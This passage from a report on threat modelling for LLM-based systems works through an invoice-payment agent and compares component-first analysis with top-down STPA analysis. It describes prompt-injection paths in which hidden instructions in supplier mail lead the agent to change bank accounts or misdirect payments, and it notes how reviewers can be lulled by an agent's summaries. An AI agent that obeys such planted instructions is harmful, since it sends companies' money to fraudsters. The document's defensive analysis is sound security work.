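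Analysts may also fail to list a loss, as the wargame's defenders failed to list a hazard. The invoice company lists three losses: paying the wrong party, leaking supplier data and failing to pay what it owes. None of these covers overpayment, even though hazard H-1 mentions the amount. A supplier that inflates its price is the right party, receives its money and leaks nothing. A component-first analyst would probably notice the gap, because an approved price in the document store becomes a precedent for later invoices, and no listed loss covers the harm this could cause. The company should add a fourth loss, L-4, for paying a supplier more than it owes. Any component finding that seems harmful but leads to no listed loss is a reason to review the list.

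Finally, the results go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe a sudden version, in which a developer replaces a model overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to the old one. In the gradual version, people delete alerts that have never caught anything, grant exceptions, and leave the review rules unchanged as the workload grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all weaken the controls. Requiring a new analysis after every model change would catch only the sudden version. To catch the gradual one, the company has to track measures such as the number and age of exceptions and how many invoices each approver handles in a day.

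### Getting a language model to do the drafting

Hong and colleagues propose using language models to reduce the labour. They applied a modified form of STPA to a simple assistant that recommends walking trails, with OpenAI's GPT-4o suggesting ideas at each step. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model went through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. It then helped them merge the hazards into 50, with a person deciding how finely to divide them. It also helped them think of 10 to 15 possible controls for each hazard.

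The analysis produced some useful results. It found that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions, a hazard Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis. Other hazards were weaker, such as "System lacks a centralized dashboard", which describes a missing feature rather than a dangerous state and suggests the remedy before anyone has asked what could go wrong. Hong and colleagues did design a dashboard, but found in the later steps of STPA that nothing ensured anyone would look at it. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms and a monthly check on the person responsible.

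This is one worked example in a position paper. Hong and colleagues didn't compare the results with an expert's analysis, count the wrong or useless hazards, or consider attackers. They warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model, and that those without safety training may do a more superficial analysis. They also found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so the drafts are probably better now, but a person still has to decide which of a thousand hazards matter.

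Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, had several models find the sensors, controllers and other control components described in 100 patents. The models found 65.6% of them on average with one prompt. Combining the answers to four differently worded prompts raised the share to 92.1%. Four independent attempts would together have missed only 1.4% (0.344⁴) rather than 7.9%, so some components were evidently hard to find however the prompt was worded.

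Chen and Fleming designed the method for cases where the document contains everything relevant. The invoice company's documents may not mention that the approver never opens the original invoice, in which case no prompt could extract that fact from them.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software for this kind of work and reports high accuracy on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built.

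*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the drafting tool can fail too. It may cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a requirement too vague to test, or keep no record of which model produced what. In the paper's own tool, ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. For the invoice assistant, this would guarantee that the model addressed all 16 cases, but not that it identified the right circumstances for each. In tests with models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system, which is still a lot to review.

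Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to this kind of tool and found that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system's description. If the invoice company gives the tool documents from its vendor or suppliers, the company should treat them, like invoices, as text that might contain instructions.

A model may be most useful for suggesting stakeholders and losses, where omissions are harmful and a person can discard a bad suggestion in seconds. Letting the model decide what to leave out is riskier. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to propose loss scenarios and another to group them, and caution that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

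### What goes wrong when analysts start from the parts

Component-first analysis can produce long lists of risks, and the 78 in the machine-learning list described earlier are a modest example. Top-down analysis can also produce long lists, as the 1,159 hazards show, but it links each hazard to a loss that someone can compare with other losses. An analyst who knows only that the mail server has a weakness can't tell how much that weakness matters.

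Security teams usually handle long lists of threats by scoring each one. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, tried this on a healthcare assistant that uses a language model. They first applied STRIDE to each element of the assistant's data-flow diagram and added threats from ATLAS and OWASP. They then arranged the threats into attack trees whose goals were interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to records.

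To score each step, they looked for a similar published vulnerability and used its exploitability rating from CVSS, the standard severity scale for vulnerabilities. The rating depends on how remotely an attacker can work, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. They used the rating of the easiest step where an attacker could choose between steps, and the rating of the hardest where an attacker needed several. They added the impact only once, at the attacker's goal.

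Many of the paths scored about 7.5 out of 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the scores differ little because most of the attacks need only a network connection and they gave every goal the same impact. They recommend using the scores to compare defences. For prompt injection, exploitability started at 3.89, the highest value the formula allows. It fell to 2.22 with safeguards around the model's input and to 1.62 with better protection of every route to that input. Adding human approval to both left it at 1.62.

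That last result follows from the scoring rule, which counts only the hardest step, and doesn't show that approval is useless. The rule also gives any human check the same credit, so the invoice company would get the same credit whether its approver read the original invoice or a summary written by a manipulated agent.

The other failure is that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the invoice assistant's six parts have 15 pairs, while a system with 20 parts has 190. An attack on three parts in a particular order could take 120 routes through six parts and 6,840 through 20, which is too many for anyone to examine by hand.

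Most pairs of parts in a large system don't exchange anything directly, so an analyst can drop them. Only about half of the invoice assistant's 15 pairs have a direct connection. But this shortcut considers only the connections that the designers intended. The bug in the mail server was dangerous because the server could write to the file with the agent's standing instructions, a link that nobody would have drawn. Software can also go through the combinations, as in the asset-centric method from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, but it can search only for attacks that somebody has described. Starting from a loss also narrows the search, as the attack tree did for MAESTRO's layers.

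### A combined procedure

Nagaraja and Bahsi combined the two approaches by building a list of component threats and then arranging it under goals. They found that many different threats led through a few main paths and shared weak points, where one defence could block several attacks. But every node in their trees came from the earlier list, so a step missing from the list could not appear in a path. It seems better to start with the losses, use them to decide which components deserve attention, and then let the component results correct the picture:

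1. Name the losses and hazards.
2. Draw the control structure and the data flows.
3. Choose the few paths that lead to a loss.
4. Analyse in depth only the components on those paths.
5. Use the weaknesses measured there to revise the ranking of the paths.
6. Repeat after stated changes.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a similar exchange at AI developers. Test results would inform the analyst's account of what each controller believes, and the resulting loss scenarios would update the threat model. The paper presents these links as worth investigating but does not report trying them.

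For the invoice company, the first step gives the three original losses plus overpayment. The second needs both drawings, because the control structure shows who relies on whom, while the data flows show where information could leak. An analyst might then choose these five paths:

| Path | Loss | Main parts involved |
|---|---|---|
| A forged letter or hidden instruction makes the agent change a supplier's account | L-1, L-3 | Mail intake, agent, supplier database, approver, payment tool |
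| A hidden instruction makes the agent queue a payment to the wrong supplier | L-1, L-3 | Mail intake, agent, approver, payment tool |
| An inflated price becomes a precedent | L-4 | Document store, agent, approver |
| A payment reference carries a competitor's prices | L-2 | Mail intake, document store, agent, approver, payment tool |
| A thief changes an account with a stolen staff login | L-1, L-3 | Supplier database, approver, payment tool |

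The approver is on all five paths and the agent is on four, so these two need the closest examination. A routine check of logins and updates is enough for mail intake, as long as someone also asks what else its server can write to.

In the fourth step, the analyst asks component-first questions about what an outsider can add to the agent's input and what the approver can see that the agent did not write. Here, the approver can see only what the agent wrote.

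The company could add the supplier's entry from the database to the approval screen. But the agent can edit that database, so the screen would accurately display the fraudster's account. The details have to come from somewhere else, which gives this requirement:

*The approval screen must show the payee's name and account directly from a record that the agent cannot edit, and the payment tool must pay that account.*

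Finance would keep this record and add an account only after the phone check described earlier. The agent could still update the supplier database, but its changes would no longer determine where money goes. The requirement would also stop an attacker from changing the account between approval and payment.

It doesn't stop the agent from choosing the wrong supplier. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction that makes the agent queue a payment owed to a competitor to its own account instead. The payment tool would accept that account because finance has confirmed it. The approver now has the information to notice the switch, but may not use it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its work tends to confirm what the agent meant to do. They inferred this from how the review is organised and did not measure it, so the company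 should test its own approvers.

For the test, the company puts false payments into the normal queue. In each one, the agent's summary gives the right supplier, but the screen shows a different one. The payment tool holds these payments back whatever the approver decides.

The top-down analysis sets the pass mark. Suppose the company will accept this path succeeding 3% of the time, and an attacker can get such a payment into the queue 64% of the time (the invented figure from the attack tree). The approvers can then miss at most about 5% of these payments (0.03 ÷ 0.64). If they catch all of 60 false payments, the company can be fairly confident they meet this standard, because approvers who miss 5% would catch all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

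Sixty false payments in one week would put everyone on guard. If the company handles 300 invoices a week and spreads the test over 12 weeks, fewer than 2% of the payments will be false. That is probably still a higher rate than the approvers would normally see. People who know about a test also check more carefully, so the company should treat the result as a best case.

If the approvers miss six of the 60, the path would succeed about 6% of the time, twice what the company will accept. It should then go to the top of the list, and the company would need another control, such as having the payment tool compare the payee with the name on the purchase order. If the approvers catch all 60, the inflated price deserves attention next, because the new screen doesn't tell the approver what a fair price is.

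How much of the procedure to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Start again from |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Component tests (step 4) |
| The number of invoices per approver rises sharply | Component tests (step 4) |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | Diagrams (step 2) |
| A new source of text reaches the agent | Diagrams (step 2) |
| The company uses the assistant for something else, such as staff expenses | Losses (step 1) |

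A new model might also do things the old one couldn't, so if component tests turn up unfamiliar behaviour, the analyst should go back to the diagrams.

The argument for the procedure is based on the weaknesses of the two approaches. Nagaraja and Bahsi did their case study on paper and didn't compare their results with those of a team that used only one approach.

### When one approach is enough

Component-first analysis is enough for a simple system with well-understood connections. For example, the invoice company could examine its mail software and model separately if the model only sorted incoming email into folders and staff still handled every message. The worst likely result would be an invoice in the wrong folder. The company would have to reconsider this approach once the model could delete or reply to messages.

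A supplier that sells only a model is in a similar position for a different reason. It can't list its customers' losses because it doesn't know whether they will connect the model to a payment tool or a recipe book. It can test the model thoroughly, describe the weaknesses it can't fix, and leave customers to work out what these could lead to. The supplier still faces losses of its own, such as theft of the model, and may need a top-down analysis of how it develops and uses the model internally.

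Top-down analysis alone can be enough before a design exists, since there are no components to test. If the company decides at that stage that the agent must never edit bank details, it only needs to check that the finished agent lacks permission to edit them. It doesn't need to measure how often a hidden instruction makes the agent do so.

*Performing threat modelling*, guidance from the UK's Department for Education, recommends an approach that fits the scale, complexity and importance of the service. It calls for teams to consider both system failures and component vulnerabilities, and to repeat the threat modelling when they plan significant changes.

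### What official guidance asks for

The NCSC gives the clearest advice on direction, which is to use both perspectives. Burnap adds a reason to involve people at different levels of an organisation. Staff who depend on a component may see its failure as their biggest risk, while senior managers may barely notice it, so someone has to describe the risks in a way that both groups will act on.

NIST's general guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, is mandatory for US government agencies. Burnap summarises its steps as preparing the assessment, conducting it, communicating the results and maintaining it as things change. Burnap lists the guide among component-driven methods, although the organisation chooses its assessment approach while preparing. The guide has analysts identify threats before vulnerabilities, an order Burnap questions because it assumes they can identify all the threats. Burnap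 suggests that some organisations might look for vulnerabilities first, which seems sensible for AI because new attacks appear so often. NIST has also published an example that combines the approaches. According to Nagaraja and Bahsi, it applies a system model, STRIDE and attack trees to genomic sequencing.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers and operators to analyse threats to their systems and manage the risks. It doesn't prescribe whether to start from the whole system or its components, and it contains elements of both approaches. Before creating an AI system, an organisation must document the problem it wants to solve and the security risks, which is close to starting from purpose. It must also keep an inventory of its assets and how they depend on one another, which is where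 a component-first analyst would begin.

ETSI is more specific about when to repeat threat modelling. Organisations must do so when they introduce or update a setting that creates security risks, at any stage of the system's life. The invoice company, for example, would have to revisit its analysis if a new setting let the agent edit phone numbers as well as bank accounts. ETSI also recommends that organisations carry out regular reviews and that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again.

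ETSI's examples of attacks that a threat model should cover are data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). All three concern the model or its data. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction, but a team that treated these three examples as a complete list could formally comply and still miss the false change of bank details.

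Two other provisions are more useful for the invoice company. Developers must tell a system's operators about any threat they find but can't resolve, so that the operators can include it in their own threat models. This gives the company grounds to ask its vendor how often hidden instructions succeed. An organisation that relies on human oversight to control a risk must also design, verify and maintain technical measures to support that oversight. An approval screen that displays only the agent's summary would be hard to defend under that rule.
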